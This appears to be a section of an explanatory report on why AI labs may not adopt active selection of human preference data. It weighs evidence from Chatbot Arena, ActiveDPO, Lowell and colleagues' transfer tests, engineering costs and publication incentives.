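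The platform still changes its sampling weights as models are added and removed, but adaptive sampling doesn't help with every use of its votes. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* tested adaptive sampling on about 140,000 stored votes between 52 models, to learn which model to use for each broad category of prompt. After 300 comparisons, it did about as well as uniform sampling, and neither was much better than guessing, possibly because the best models are now so close that none consistently wins a whole category. Three hundred comparisons is also a small number for 52 models, which form 1,326 pairs.

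Visitors also write the prompts on Chatbot Arena, and many of these prompts don't reveal differences between the models. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that ranking models efficiently requires choosing the prompts as well as the models, and derives a sampling rule that favours prompts on which the models differ. Chatbot Arena gave up choosing the prompts in return for a free and varied supply of them.

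### Unproven gains

Labs may have found the published results for preference data unconvincing. The three experiments from 2026 that compared active selection with random choice all used simulated raters. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) similarly had a reward model, rather than people, judge each new pair of answers.

The rule works like a D-optimal design, but its features come from the model being trained. For each answer, it calculates a gradient showing how the model's weights would need to change to raise that answer's implied reward. It then picks the pair whose gradients differ in the direction least covered by earlier picks. In experiments with models of two to seven billion parameters, it led to higher average rewards than random selection and two older rules.

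Some other results are less encouraging for labs. One of the older rules, from Muldrew and colleagues, did worse than random choice on Llama 2 7B. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests this is because a capable model's own answers already make good training pairs, so even a random pair teaches it something useful. If this trend continued to frontier-sized models, selection would add little. But this is an extrapolation, because neither team tested a model above seven billion parameters.

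A lab could test a selection rule on its own models and raters, but the test is expensive. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, note that a team can't measure how much selection has saved without also collecting a large random sample. To find out whether 50,000 selected comparisons are as useful as 100,000 random ones, for example, a lab has to buy both sets. At $20 per comparison, they would cost $3 million, $1 million more than the random set alone. The lab would recover the extra million only if the rule worked equally well in later projects.

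Lowell and colleagues found that a selection rule's success in one setting was a poor predictor of its success in another. They tested several rules on four text-classification datasets. In 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training size, at least one rule beat random selection. But practitioners have to choose one rule in advance, and individual rules beat random selection in only 60.9% of cases. Even changing the word embeddings greatly affected the results.

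The best-known recent methods have a well-documented lack of public tests with live raters. Whether this deters labs from using them is conjecture, because labs may have tested them privately.

### Selected data and the next model

A dataset often stays in use after the model that helped choose it has been replaced. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) discusses this as the "test of time" problem, a name from a 2009 survey by Settles. If a rule picks examples because one model's predictions on them are uncertain, the next model may need different examples, and the old set no longer represents the full range of cases.

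Lowell and colleagues tested whether training data selected by one classifier helps train another, using a support vector machine and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. The transferred data beat a random sample of the same size in only 37.5% of cases. For example, in distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones, the LSTM reached 86.7% accuracy with random data, 87.6% with data it had selected itself, and 85.8% with data the CNN had selected. Transfer worked much better for finding names of people and places in text, where selected data almost always beat random data, whichever model had selected it.

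Those classifiers were very different, and more similar models may need more similar data. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with three related models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and compared three selection rules across 72 transfers.

| What the rule looks for | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random |
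|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (entropy) | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Diversity (core-set) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Both (BADGE) | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| All three rules | 40 | 15 | 17 |

When the team left out the period before the first 500 labels, the counts for all three rules improved to 56, 11 and 5, and uncertainty alone did nearly as well as the combined rule. The choice of rule had more effect than the choice of models on how similar the selected examples were. A lab could therefore reduce the risk by selecting for variety as well as uncertainty, and by collecting enough data. BAL-PM, the algorithm from Melo and colleagues, already selects preference data for both uncertainty and variety, spreading its choices across different kinds of prompt.

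There is less evidence for preference data. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on non-overlapping sets of examples, then trained each with DPO on three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best result for one model and the worst for the other, which supports their argument that a selection rule should take account of the model being trained. But they had grouped the preference data by content rather than using an algorithm to select it for either model, so the experiment doesn't show how useful comparisons actively selected for one model would be for later ones. Because the initial training sets did not overlap, the two models also probably differed more in which data would help them than two successive versions from one lab would.

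Random preference data also becomes outdated, which is why labs such as Meta already collect new comparisons for each round. Selection is therefore at a disadvantage only if selected pairs lose their value faster than random ones. That would matter most for a reward model that is still trained on old comparisons, as Llama 3's was. A selection rule that fits one model very closely, as Lin's is designed to do, may be the most affected. Researchers have documented selected data becoming outdated for classifiers, but this is only a plausible concern for preference data.

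### Contracts and engineering

Selection algorithms can still work with vendors' weekly batches, although the batches limit how much the algorithms can learn from new labels. Lin's rule chooses 50 pairs at a time and updates its record of what it has covered after each pick, so the pairs in one batch don't all provide the same information. OpenAI's moderation system also worked in cycles.

Waiting seems to be less of a problem for practitioners than it once was. In 2009, the few active learning users who commented identified annotators' idle time as a critical issue. In the 2025 survey, 32 of the 63 users said they would accept a wait of ten hours or more between rounds, and 13 of those would wait as long as it took. A lab with a large workforce under contract may be less willing to wait. The batch schedule is documented, but it is conjecture that contracts have kept a lab from using a selection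 rule.

There is better evidence that the engineering burden discourages adoption. In the 2025 survey, people who had used active learning but found it less than fully effective blamed setup overhead and a lack of suitable tools, among other things. The newest methods for selecting preference data are more demanding than those most of these respondents had used. Lin's rule calculates gradients for 3,000 answers to choose 50 pairs, or 60 per label. Lin and colleagues had to compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers to make storage manageable. They argue that human labels cost far more than this computation, which is often true, but a lab also has to consider what happens if the system fails during a training run.

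Failures are easier to contain in the published selection methods that developers have adopted. Delta learning, which Ai2 used for Olmo 3, needs only a fixed pair of models, and Apple could apply its cohesion filter after its raters had finished, so a failure in either method would not leave raters waiting.

These examples are consistent with the engineering explanation but don't prove it, because neither method chooses which comparisons human raters will make. OpenAI's moderation project maintained a loop between a model and human annotators, so labs can manage the engineering when they expect a large enough benefit. With preference data, a lab would take on a harder system for a smaller and less certain gain. The harder engineering and weaker payoff together are probably the best-supported explanation for cases where labs really don't use the published methods, but no frontier lab has publicly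 confirmed it.

### Incentives in research

Researchers may also be producing the wrong kind of evidence. A new selection rule is an obvious subject for a paper, while a careful study showing that random selection works about as well may seem less interesting. Researchers have little reason to spend months improving a baseline they hope to beat.

Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on choosing comparisons reported savings of two to five times. But when Lin and colleagues tested two of the earlier methods, neither worked consistently across models and datasets. Lowell and colleagues' 2018 results show how this can happen without dishonesty. If researchers try several rules on a dataset and emphasise the one that performs best, selection looks more reliable than it will be for someone who must choose a rule in advance.

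Romberg and colleagues want researchers to simplify active learning instead of adding algorithms, and suggest testing whether established strategies work. They also ask for more reports of practical use and for guidelines on which method suits which task. These requests show that specialists see a problem, but not that journals and conferences cause it. Papers with negative results do get published, including *Random Is Hard to Beat* and Lowell's paper. Older rules may also fail in later tests because the models and training methods have changed. The fragile results are well documented, but the role of publication incentives is therefore conjecture.

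### How much of the gap is secrecy

Labs may use more of these methods than they disclose. Romberg and colleagues ran a survey partly because people often don't document how they use active learning in practice, and a frontier lab has commercial reasons to say even less. The known cases of adoption come from organisations that wanted to share their methods. Chatbot Arena needed people to trust its ranking, and OpenAI presented its moderation system as a blueprint for others. A lab would gain much more from keeping secret a cheaper way to collect preference data for its flagship model.

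OpenAI's moderation paper also weakens the argument that labs have overlooked active selection. By 2022, OpenAI had staff who could build an active selection system and evidence that it worked on rare content. It may have considered the same approach for preference data and rejected it, or used it without disclosing it.

Google DeepMind is a similar case. Asghari and colleagues drew their prompts from a collection that Google routinely uses for post-training, but they never say that Google trains Gemini with their method. They list choosing prompts and handling longer conversations as future work, which suggests that the method has not reached a product. But they deliberately left out some details of the method, so they may also have left out any use in Gemini.
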